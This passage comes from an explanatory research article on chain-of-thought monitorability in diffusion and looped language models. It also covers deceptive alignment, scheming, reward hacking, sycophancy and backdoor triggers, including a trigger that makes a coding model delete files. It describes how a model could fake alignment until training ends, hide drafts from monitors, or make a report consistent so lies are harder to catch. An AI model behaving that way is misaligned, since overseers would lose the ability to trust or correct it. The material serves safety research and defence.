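Engels and colleagues agree that their results may not hold for other models. They stress that their formula for the vectors pulls them towards token embeddings, and that a different design or training process might make the state much more opaque. DiffusionGemma also began as Gemma 4, which had already learned to reason in words. Larger canvases would let a model do more work before it has to finish any text.

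They also concede that their argument is "not airtight". Even an ordinary chain of thought can mislead, and calling a list of likely tokens readable could lead people to treat deceptive reasoning as harmless. In *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, a post about the same study, they rate the model as harder to follow than its autoregressive counterparts, because someone can know what each state contains without knowing how the model got from one to the next.

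Monitoring the intermediate steps would also require more reading. With twelve steps per canvas and only one token recorded for each position at each step, a monitor would have to read $12 \times 256 = 3{,}072$ tokens for every 256 tokens of finished text. Much of that would be repetition, which a program could filter out. So far, DiffusionGemma's finished text has been about as informative to monitors as Gemma 4's, so the extra reading may not be necessary yet.

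### Looped models

Looped transformers also run the same network several times, but nothing pulls the state between runs towards words. Ouro, a family of open models from ByteDance, normally runs its layers four times for each token. The 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48 layers, so each token goes through 192 layers' worth of computation. The unreadable path ends when the model writes the token.

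Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether more loops make the written reasoning less informative. In some of their tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. A second model read the chain of thought and judged whether it admitted to relying on the guess. The score compares how often this monitor noticed with how often the guess must have made the difference:

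$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share of correct answers flagged}}{\text{share of correct answers due to the guess}},\ 1\right)$$

If a model is right 80% of the time with the guess and 40% without it, the guess accounts for at least half of its correct answers. A monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers would then score 0.6.

The clearest declines came when the prompt also told the model to hide what had influenced it. These are the results for the 1.4-billion-parameter version:

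| Subject | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |

The other five tasks showed no comparable decline in how much the chain of thought revealed. On the three tasks in the table, changes in accuracy or reasoning length didn't fully explain the drop. Some written examples suggest that with more loops, the model treated the guess as a check on its own work or left it out.

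Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were less monitorable overall. That comparison is less precise because the models differed in training data and other ways. The available looped models are also small. Still, the results suggest that opaque depth makes hidden reasoning possible but doesn't determine whether a model does it, which fits the findings on DiffusionGemma.

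The question became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models'. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Astra generates text autoregressively, but some people have speculated that it is looped. Greater ability could also explain the change, since a more capable model needs fewer written steps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

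## When the answer comes before the reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought is a good way to monitor it only if the written reasoning helped produce the answer. An autoregressive model can compute the answer internally before it starts writing its reasoning. A diffusion model can write the answer before filling in the reasoning that precedes it in the text, and DiffusionGemma tends to do this on easy problems. On hard problems, both kinds of model depend more on what they write. In tests, DiffusionGemma's text was about as informative to monitors as Gemma 4's, but the replies were long, and DiffusionGemma writes long replies largely in order.

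### What left-to-right order guarantees

When an autoregressive model writes its reasoning before its answer, the network can use that reasoning to produce the answer, and the reasoning can't depend on an answer token that doesn't exist yet. But the network may still work out the answer in its internal vectors first and then write steps that lead to it, or it may ignore the steps after writing them.

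Researchers often test for this by planting hints, as in the experiments on looped models. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava, whom the paper cites, warn that such tests can make reasoning look less faithful than it is.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes chains of thought that leave out important parts of a model's decision. It also cites earlier work in which models answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?".

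But a monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model's reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. The experiments suggest that it might.

### Easy and hard questions

How much the reasoning matters depends on how hard the question is. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked when the answer settles inside two large autoregressive models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped at many points in each chain of thought and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

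- with a probe that reads the network's activations
- by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once
- by asking another model whether the text so far had indicated an answer

On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, long before the third. The model kept writing out its deliberation after it could already answer the question. On GPQA Diamond, which has harder science questions, all three methods improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement, where 0 means that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

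They also found that when a model wrote that it was backtracking or had just realised something, the probe usually recorded large shifts in confidence during the same reply, so most of these visible changes of mind were real.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a written step affects what comes after it. They took correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B, an autoregressive model, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue.

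| Test | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answers after the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model ignored the altered step or corrected it. The kind of change differs between the tests in the table, since Jia and Mu altered numbers in GSM8K and statements in the other two. But when they altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, the share of wrong answers rose to 64.5%, so difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of change.

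Jia and Mu see problems for monitoring on easy tasks, where the text has little bearing on the answer, and on hard tasks, where a bad step does its damage before a monitor can intervene. The second problem seems less serious. A monitor can often read the reasoning before anyone acts on the answer, and on these tasks the reasoning is worth reading because the model followed it.

### Masked models that fill in the answer first

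In plain masked diffusion, the sampler doesn't change tokens after filling them in, so researchers can directly observe the order in which it fills them in. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) calls a reply "answer-first" if the sampler filled in the answer before the median token of the reasoning printed above it. On 1,069 GSM8K questions, 15.9% of LLaDA's replies were answer-first. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised this to 24.5%.

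Yeom and colleagues then restricted the sampler to the 16 positions starting at the leftmost gap. With the step-by-step prompt, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 83.2%. The restriction corrected 57.6% of the errors in answer-first replies and 21.9% of the other errors.

On competition mathematics with a 512-token canvas, 73.9% of LLaDA's replies were answer-first, and the sampler typically filled in 77% of the reasoning after the answer. With a 1,024-token canvas, the 77% fell to 2%. On the short canvas, LLaDA often fixed an answer early and then wrote until it ran out of space. Dream, which started from an autoregressive model, filled in only about 2% of its reasoning after the answer even at 512 tokens. Starting from an autoregressive model may explain the difference, but Dream also differs from LLaDA in other ways.

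LLaDA's sampler fills in the most confident predictions first, so low-confidence answers tend to come later. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, gave LLaDA arithmetic problems and told it to print the answer before the reasoning. The sampler filled in the answer at about step 10 of 256 for the sum of three numbers, and at about step 203 for the hardest formula, $(X - Y \times Z) \times W$. The network's confidence was lower for the harder answers.

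A diffusion model can place the answer before the reasoning in its output and still work through the reasoning before settling on the answer. Across three sets of problems, placing the answer first reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, by up to 67%, but reduced LLaDA's by at most 14%. Delaying an answer doesn't guarantee that it is correct, though, and LLaDA got almost every problem of the hardest type wrong. The sampler also chooses which tokens to fill in based on the network's confidence rather than the problem's difficulty, so it can commit early to a wrong answer if the network is confident in it. This may partly explain why LLaDA so often settles on an answer before the reasoning in competition mathematics, where it is usually wrong.

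To test whether an early answer does harm, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions. They reserved one position for the answer letter, after 280 positions for reasoning, and kept it blank until step 140. For comparison, they delayed one reasoning token that the sampler would otherwise have filled at about the same time as the answer.

| Model | No delay | One reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
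|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream 7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models, so their reasoning was useful when it came before the answer. Reserving a position for the answer exaggerated the problem, because it made the models answer much earlier than they do in ordinary replies.

The opposite happened in fact-checking. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave LLaDA 500 claims with evidence and asked for a justification followed by a verdict. LLaDA settled on the verdict within the first few steps. When Devasier held the verdict back until the model had written 90% of the justification, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. With the evidence already in the prompt, the model may not have needed intermediate steps, and mistakes in its short justifications led it to abandon correct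 verdicts.

Devasier also forced LLaDA to start from a wrong verdict. In 56% of cases it rationalised the verdict, mostly through bad logic or invented facts. In the other 44% it wrote a justification that contradicted the verdict. When Devasier then showed LLaDA these justifications and left the verdict blank, LLaDA was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it was shown human-written justifications for the correct verdict. A justification that began as a rationalisation can therefore still sway the model when the verdict is left blank. The 97.1% figure shows that LLaDA can follow a good argument, but not that it normally relies on its own.

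### Inside DiffusionGemma's canvas

DiffusionGemma can revise tokens, so its answer and its reasoning can each change in response to the other. Engels and colleagues recorded the network's most likely tokens at every denoising step, numbered from 0, and followed several replies from noise to finished text.

Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, DiffusionGemma fixed the length of the reply before most of the words. After a single step, the network gave nearly 100% probability to padding, the token that fills unused space, at every position beyond 55. The finished reply had 50 tokens. The padding probabilities also give an estimate of the length:

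$$\mathbb{E}_t[L] = \sum_{i} \left(1 - p_t^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability of padding at position $i$ in step $t$. If five positions had padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1, the expected length would be $1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0 = 3.3$ tokens. When Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences they asked for, the estimate was close after one step and almost exact after three.

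In another example, the model was instructed to state how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning.

| Step | Most likely answer | Rest of the canvas |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Split about evenly between one digit and two, with 12 the leading two-digit answer | Two versions of the text after the answer, one of them shifted by a position |
| 4 | 9, with moderate confidence | One version, with the reasoning unfinished |
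| 7 | 8, with high confidence | Reasoning filled in, including the square roots of 400 and 800 |

Eight squares lie strictly between 400 and 800, from $21^2 = 441$ to $28^2 = 784$. Nine is also correct if $20^2 = 400$ counts, so the network may have changed its interpretation of "between" rather than corrected a miscalculation. Either way, the answer changed as the reasoning took shape, but Engels and colleagues didn't block the reasoning to confirm that it caused the change.

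The reasoning here was probably more important than the printed order makes it look. Someone reading only the finished reply might think that the model answered at once and then justified itself. When LLaDA generates the answer before the reasoning, the printed order has the opposite effect and makes the reasoning look more important than it was.

This kind of revision sometimes fails because the network can assign high probability to an early answer, and to the words around it, before the reasoning has settled. This often happens when a new answer would need a different number of tokens, since all the later words would have to move.

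At step 3, the canvas held two candidate sequences at once. Engels and colleagues compare this to a search that keeps several options open. The two sequences differed mainly in the number of digits and the spacing, and the researchers found no convincing example of DiffusionGemma holding two long passages with different meanings. The palindrome experiment described earlier comes closer, since its two candidate phrases had little in common.

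In code, DiffusionGemma often works from the centre outwards. When asked for a function to find a particular stretch of a list, it wrote the function's name and the markers around the code first, then the main loop, and finally the variables and comments above the loop. A comment that reads like a plan may therefore describe code the model had already written, so a monitor shouldn't treat it as evidence of a plan that came before the code.

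In the last example, a necessary step is missing from the finished text. The prompt asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, but to write "Gold" instead of any 3 in the units place. With the ordinary Fibonacci numbers, the output would be:

1, 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold, 21

To get 5 and 8, the model needs the 3 that "Gold" replaces. When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, worked out the later terms, and put in "Gold" only after those terms stopped changing. Sometimes "Gold" never became the most likely token, and the 3 stayed.

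A reader can easily recover the missing 3, because the prompt explains what "Gold" means. In other tasks, the model might erase a step that nobody could reconstruct. An autoregressive model can also use a number it never writes, but it would have to keep that number in its internal vectors. DiffusionGemma wrote the 3 on the canvas as an ordinary digit, where a record of the denoising steps would show it.

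### When DiffusionGemma needs its reasoning

The researchers who found the palindrome example in August 2026 also tested whether DiffusionGemma's answers depend on its written reasoning. They used four kinds of problem: trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting, hard arithmetic, and chains of calculations in which each step uses the previous result. Three language models rated the difficulty of each problem based only on the problem and its correct answer.

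The researchers tested how much the answer depended on the reasoning by replacing a share of the reasoning tokens with random ones, holding these in place at every denoising step, and checking whether the answer changed. They averaged how often it changed over several shares and compared this with how often it changed when they held the model's own reasoning in place. They also measured when the answer settled, meaning the step after which its tokens no longer changed, and took the median of five runs per problem.

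On harder problems, damaging the reasoning changed the answer more often, and the answer settled later. When the answer depended little on the reasoning, the network's uncertainty about the answer fell before the reasoning had settled, but when the answer depended heavily on it, that uncertainty stayed high until the reasoning had settled.

This matches the findings on autoregressive models, where the written steps also matter most on hard questions. The pattern favors monitoring, because dangerous plans are more likely to resemble hard problems than easy ones. But a task that is hard for today's model may be easy for a later one, which could then reach the answer before writing any reasoning.

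The test might also underestimate how much DiffusionGemma uses its reasoning. Its training consists largely of recovering text from random tokens, which trains it to ignore them. Jia and Mu instead insert a plausible but wrong step, which would be harder to ignore. The results for DiffusionGemma alone can't show whether diffusion makes rationalisation more common, but running both tests on Gemma 4 as well would.

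### Monitorability compared with Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues compared the two models using three types of test from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues (2025). In each test, a monitor reads a model's whole reply, including its chain of thought, and tries to work out something about how the model reached its answer.

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint. If the model's behaviour changes, the monitor has to work out from the text that the added material made a difference.
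- Process tests use problems that can only be solved with one of a few known methods, such as a particular theorem. The monitor has to find evidence that the model used one of them.
- Outcome-property tests use tasks in which the result gives away what the model did. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes the checks, for instance, the model must have got around the checks, and the monitor looks for signs of this in the text.

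The score, called G-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negatives.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores, but the comparison covers only half of the twelve public datasets.

| Type | Compared | Dropped |
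|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Hints on two sets of multiple-choice questions; hints in cipher; a user's opinion that someone in a story was in the wrong | Hints on competition mathematics; personal details about the user; the opinion that the person was not in the wrong; the story told as the user's own; a threat to delete the model if it shows dangerous knowledge |
| Process | Theorems in mathematics; theorems in physics | – |
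| Outcome-property | – | Questions about a chart that is missing from the prompt |

Engels and colleagues dropped five intervention datasets because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change in the prompt, which left the monitor with too little to detect. They dropped the chart dataset because DiffusionGemma never pretended to have completed the task. These were sensible reasons, but the dropped datasets included the two that tested for deliberate underperformance and for lying about a task. The results therefore show how well monitors can detect the influence of a hint or the use of a theorem, but provide little evidence of how well they would catch dishonesty.

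DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought on every dataset, and developers can't set the length of either model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so the difference in length probably put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage in the comparison.

The other difference probably worked in its favour. The replies ran over many canvases, so most of the reasoning was complete before the model began the canvas containing the answer, much as it would be for Gemma 4. Every example of an answer changing or a step disappearing occurred within a single canvas, where Engels and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring could work less well.

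### The forum debate of 2025

Soon after Google showed Gemini Diffusion in May 2025, members of the forum LessWrong began to discuss whether people could monitor such models. *Which AI Safety techniques will be ineffective against diffusion models?* (2025), a post on the forum, asked whether chain-of-thought monitoring would still work or whether the intermediate states would be too incoherent to read. The first commenter guessed that the method wouldn't transfer well.

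A commenter in another thread, *Gemini Diffusion watch this space*, cited a remark by the AI safety researcher Peter Barnett that there was no clear way to get a faithful chain of thought from a diffusion model. The commenter compared how these models revise text to "neuralese", a term for reasoning in vectors that people can't read. They also suspected that a model that considers its whole reply at once might more easily form long-term goals. They suggested studying how diffusion models scale and building tools to interpret them before training powerful ones.

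Another participant in the thread thought the difference was exaggerated. They argued that a diffusion model is autoregressive in practice for any substantial amount of text, because it writes one block after another. On this view, diffusion is a more general form of predicting several tokens at once.

DiffusionGemma mostly supports the second view for long replies. It writes ordinary reasoning, finishes each canvas before starting the next, and gives monitors about as much information as Gemma 4 does. Its intermediate states are also mostly readable. The early worry is still reasonable for short replies, where an answer can settle before its explanation and a useful step can disappear. It would also apply to longer reasoning if developers made the canvas much larger.

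Autoregressive models also write reasoning they don't need, so the faithful chain of thought that some commenters feared losing was never guaranteed. DiffusionGemma's good results may also be partly due to its warm start.

### What a record of the denoising steps would add

The finished text of an autoregressive model also shows the order in which the model wrote it, so a reader can pick any token and see exactly what text the model had when it generated that token. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* explains that this isn't possible within a diffusion canvas, where a word near the end may have helped determine one near the beginning. Saving the intermediate steps would restore much of this information.

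With such a record, a monitor could check whether an answer had settled before its explanation. It could detect the missing 3 in the "Gold" sequence and show that 9 was the leading answer before 8. Boppana and colleagues had to train probes to find out when an autoregressive model's answer had settled, whereas a diffusion model's predictions for the answer position are available from the first step.

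The record would have to include the network's most likely tokens as well as the canvas, because an answer of 9 predicted with moderate confidence might never appear on the canvas. A monitor would also have to handle words whose likely positions change. When DiffusionGemma wrote a function about balanced brackets, the word "bracket" was likely at many neighbouring positions before its final position was set.

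The network's confidence may be useful too. Asaria and colleagues measured DiffusionGemma's entropy when it accepted each token and checked whether low entropy went with correct answers. On GSM8K math problems, a randomly chosen correct answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 75% of the time. On factual questions, this happened 47% of the time, no better than chance. A monitor could therefore use confidence as a clue to errors in mathematics, but not as a general test of truth.

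Yeom and colleagues stress that the order in which tokens become permanent doesn't show when the network finished the underlying calculation. An answer that appears after three steps has already had three full passes of the network, each of which could use the whole question. If a model settles on an answer while writing its first canvas but doesn't state it until the tenth, even a complete record may look normal, as an autoregressive model's text would.

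Engels and colleagues haven't yet tested whether monitors do better with a record of the denoising steps, but they suggest trying it. They separately propose new tests in which the model completes its reasoning in fewer than 256 tokens. Combining the two would be especially informative, because the finished text is most likely to leave something out when the reasoning fits on a single canvas.

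## Deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training to protect a different goal, which it pursues once training can no longer change it. The arguments for expecting such models concern what training rewards and what the model knows, so they apply to diffusion models as much as to autoregressive ones. Diffusion could make the deception easier to plan or conceal, but mostly within a single canvas. No one seems to have published a test for deceptive alignment in a diffusion language model. But several tools for reading a network's activations carry over from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma, probably because DiffusionGemma was developed from Gemma 4.

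### Waiting until training ends

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term and explains it with the example of a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B in as many of the five rounds as possible. The developers adjust the robot only during the first two rounds. If it goes to B in either, the adjustment makes it go to A from then on.

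| Strategy | Rounds 1 and 2 (training) | Rounds 3 to 5 (use) | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B, A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Go to A until training ends | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

A robot that understands these rules serves its own goal better by going to A until training ends. During training, it behaves exactly like a robot that really wants to reach A.

The paper sets three conditions for deceptive alignment. First, the robot's goal has to extend across training updates, since a robot with a goal limited to the present round goes straight to B and training corrects it. Second, the robot has to know that training selects for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. Third, it has to expect the threat of modification to end, or it would gain nothing by waiting. A model that wrongly expects a chance to defect might behave the same way.

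*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "scheming" for a narrower idea. It distinguishes models that pretend to be more aligned than they are, models that understand their training and aim for a high score, and schemers, which aim for a high score specifically to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. A model that aims only for a high score on the present task might also deceive its developers, but without a long-term plan.

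Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance of scheming for a model that is somewhat better than humans, consistently pursues goals, understands its situation, and has had pretraining and human feedback on long, varied tasks. DiffusionGemma is much weaker, so the estimate doesn't apply to it.

### Which premises depend on how the model writes

The two works together give an argument with five premises.

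| Premise | What it mainly depends on | What diffusion could change |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces a goal that reaches beyond the present task | The data, the rewards and the length of the tasks | Nothing directly |
| The model knows that developers are training it | Its knowledge of the world and of itself | Nothing directly |
| It works out that good behaviour now serves the goal | Its ability to reason, in text or in activations | It can do more reasoning before any text is final |
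| It keeps this from its overseers | What the overseers can read | Drafts can vanish, and early statements can change to fit later ones |
| It acts on the goal later | Its ability to notice that the threat has passed | Little |

According to the 2019 paper, a long-term goal is most plausible when training encourages one, for example through tasks in which actions in one episode affect later episodes. Developers can train either kind of model on such tasks.

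The paper also describes several ways for a model to learn about its training. Training itself may teach the model small pieces of information about what gets rewarded, because they can raise its score. The model can also find clues in its inputs. For example, a model that forecasts technology shares might receive data about current AI and could infer from it what kind of system it is. Language models can learn about their training even more easily, because the internet is full of text about how developers train them. LLaDA and Gemma 4 could both learn from such text.

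The last premise requires the goal to persist from training into use. In both kinds of model, the goal has to be in the weights, since the contents of one conversation don't carry over to the next unless a developer adds memory. The model then has to detect from the prompt that it is no longer in training.

The remaining two premises depend on where the reasoning happens. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to work out that a high training score serves its long-term goal, and has to keep checking for chances to escape or defect. An autoregressive model can do some of this reasoning in one forward pass but has to write down the rest. A diffusion model makes many passes before its text is final.

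### What can happen within a canvas

DiffusionGemma could in principle do far more unreadable computation on a canvas than Gemma 4 does between tokens, but the vectors it carries between steps have mostly turned out to hold guesses at the final text. A more practical concern is that readers normally see only the finished canvas. A plan to mislead someone could disappear before then, as a harmless digit did in the "Gold" example.

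Revision also weakens a common way of catching lies, which is to look for contradictions. Suppose a model that has run nine of ten software tests begins its report with "All ten tests passed" and then lists nine results. An autoregressive model can't change its first sentence, so the contradiction stays in the text. A diffusion model might honestly correct the opening to "Nine tests passed", or it might make up a tenth result to match it. Both reports would be consistent, so consistency is weaker evidence of honesty when a model can revise the whole report before anyone reads it. An autoregressive model can also revise a draft in its chain of thought before answering, but the original draft stays there for a monitor to read.

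All of this is limited by the self-conditioning vectors resetting at the end of each canvas. Only the finished text and its encoding pass to the next one. Anyone with the weights can recompute the encoding from the text, and it contains no record of the drafts. If DiffusionGemma formed a plan while denoising one canvas, it would have to leave some sign of the plan in the text or work it out again on the next canvas. A deception spanning many canvases would have to do this each time.

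Reinforcement learning might make a diffusion model's intermediate drafts less trustworthy or more so. A reward for the finished text can also reinforce choices that never appear in it, so training could favour drafts that help the model but that its overseers don't see. But if overseers grade only the finished text, training puts little direct pressure on the drafts to look harmless. A saved record of the denoising steps might then be less misleading than the reply, for the same reason that researchers trust a chain of thought more when training scores only the answer.

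### Counting goals and weighing costs

The best-known reason to expect schemers is a counting argument. Carlsmith argues that if scoring well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to seek a high score, whether it wants to prove theorems or fill the world with statues. Goals that produce a high score without scheming are much more specific. Training might produce a schemer's goal early, before the model understands its situation, because the goal happens to give decent results. Once the model understands its situation, turning it into a schemer might also be the easiest way for training to raise its score.

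None of these steps involves word order, attention or denoising. However, the number of goals doesn't determine what training produces. Carlsmith warns that counting goals can mislead people who neglect how strongly training selects, and the extra reasoning schemers must do may lower their scores.

To illustrate how much schemers' extra reasoning matters, suppose there are 1,000 schemer goals for every other goal that gives a high score. Suppose also that this reasoning causes each training update to reduce the schemers' relative weight by a fixed percentage.

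| Reduction per update | Ratio of schemers to others after 1,000 updates | Chance that training ends with a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 368 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 1% | 1 to 23 | 4% |

Real training adjusts one network rather than comparing thousands of goals. Still, the example shows that a small, steady penalty can outweigh a huge difference in the number of goals, while a penalty one tenth as large has almost no effect. Carlsmith accepts that the real penalty might be too small to matter.

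Architecture can affect the argument by changing how much the extra reasoning needed for scheming disadvantages a model. Carlsmith suggests increasing this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure and making them rely on readable scratch-pads. DiffusionGemma's developers applied a kind of time pressure when they trained it to finish in fewer denoising steps, although their aim was speed. Any strategic reasoning that delayed the final text would have worked against that aim. But the model still makes about a dozen passes over each canvas, and extra reasoning that fits into those passes wouldn't slow it down. It is therefore unclear whether diffusion increases or reduces the disadvantage overall, and nobody seems to have measured it.

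A related argument is that training may favour simple solutions, and there are so many schemer goals that some are probably simpler than any goal that makes a model honestly helpful. Carlsmith gives this little additional weight. Schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer can be simpler only in the part of the network that picks out one concept as the goal. If a network stored a million concepts, picking out any one of them would take about 20 bits, however complicated the concept was. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do substantially outweighs this advantage.

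A goal's simplicity depends on how easily the network can represent it, so training only by denoising could in theory favour different goals from next-token training. DiffusionGemma is a poor test of this because it may have inherited any long-term goal Gemma 4 had already acquired.

### Evidence from other models

There seem to be no published experiments on emergent misalignment, sycophancy or reward hacking in diffusion language models. *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for these models that is meant to be comprehensive, covers only safety, privacy and fairness. The closest thing to a scheming test of DiffusionGemma was the deletion threat that Engels and colleagues dropped from their monitoring comparison because the models didn't react to it. The models may have had no self-preservation goal, may not have treated the threat as real, or may not have connected it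 with their answers.

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can cause broad misbehaviour, called emergent misalignment. Two apparent remedies are to mix harmless examples into the training data and to train on harmless examples afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that, in autoregressive models, both can make a model look aligned in standard tests while leaving misbehaviour that appears only with certain cues in the prompt. This doesn't require the model to plan ahead, so it isn't scheming. A gap between behaviour in tests and in real use is therefore not enough to prove deceptive intent.

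In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but also found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the datasets. The apparently rapid recovery after corrective training largely disappeared once they controlled for reply length. Reply length therefore matters for any comparison with DiffusionGemma, whose replies are shorter than Gemma 4's.

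Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, has more than one origin. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families, taken from different stages of training. Models with only pretraining rarely gave up a correct answer when the user objected, whereas every model with later training did. When the user named an alternative, most of the models with later training gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. If the behaviour comes from later training, DiffusionGemma is more likely to show it than a diffusion model that has only been pretrained.

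Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developers intended, doesn't require left-to-right generation. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it in image generators. When a reward model scored the pictures for human appeal, the generators fell back on styles and colours that scored well. With rewards that a program could check, the pictures often lost their backgrounds or repeated whatever structure scored well. Penalising the generator for moving away from its original behaviour mostly delayed the problem, because runs with and without the penalty looked similar once they reached the same score. This supports the claim that diffusion models exploit faulty rewards as other models do, but it isn't evidence of deceptive alignment, because an image generator has no plan to deceive anyone.

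### Planted triggers

Researchers have studied backdoors in diffusion language models. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In one poisoned coding model, the word "Please" could make the model write a command that deletes files. Like a deceptively aligned model, a backdoored model behaves normally until a certain condition is met, but it doesn't need a goal or any understanding of its training.

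Two earlier studies found that fine-tuning on clean examples left backdoors in masked diffusion models intact. A likely reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the bad behaviour doesn't occur during fine-tuning and isn't corrected. Developers would have a similar problem with a model that misbehaved only when it believed that training had ended.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used the ability to fill gaps anywhere in a text to find the triggers. Their method hides one word of the prompt at a time, with the whole answer still masked, and measures two things. The influence of a word is how much the model's first predictions for the answer change when the word is hidden. Its independence is how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts it. The suspicion score for a word $x$ is the product of the two:

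$$\text{suspicion}(x) = \text{influence}(x) \times \frac{m}{m + c}$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the model gives the hidden word when it can read the rest of the prompt, and $m$ is the probability when the whole prompt is masked. These invented numbers show why both parts are useful:

| Word | Influence | $m$ | $c$ | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An important ordinary word | 2 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
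| An odd but harmless word | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| A trigger | 3 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 2.7 |

A trigger tends to fit its context badly and have a large effect on the answer. An ordinary word can also have a large effect, but it usually fits its context, and a misspelling may fit badly without changing the answer much.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 40 backdoored models built from four masked diffusion models. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts, it detected 99.3% of prompts containing a trigger, compared with 54.8% for the best method adapted from other models. The check took less than a second per prompt and ran before the model generated any text.

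They then trained each model to respond to prompts containing the trigger as it had responded to the same prompts without the trigger. The training used 512 harmless prompts and no reference answers. The backdoors' average success rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the average quality of ordinary answers went from 3.57 to 3.56 on a five-point scale.

Diffusion helps a defender here, because a next-token model can't directly predict a missing word from the words on both sides. The method probably wouldn't reveal a schemer, though, because a model's belief that training had ended would normally rest on the whole situation rather than on one out-of-place word. The method also wouldn't work on DiffusionGemma without changes, since that model reads its prompt from left to right and has no mask token for hiding a word.

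### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would need a model that researchers had deliberately given a reason to deceive, which safety researchers call a "model organism". Engels and colleagues suggest making model organisms from DiffusionGemma, including one that reasons strategically between denoising steps without showing that reasoning in its answer, but they haven't done so.

The test could start with matched copies of Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma. Researchers would give both a harmless goal, such as recommending a fictional brand of tea, and teach them that developers remove this habit whenever they find it in training. They would include no examples of models behaving differently in training and in use, because the test is whether the models develop that strategy without being shown it. Each prompt would then make clear whether the conversation was part of training or real.

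The first check would be whether the models can tell these prompts apart, since a model that can't recognise a test has no basis for behaving differently in one. The main measurement would be the gap

$$g = P(\text{recommends the tea} \mid \text{real use}) - P(\text{recommends the tea} \mid \text{training})$$

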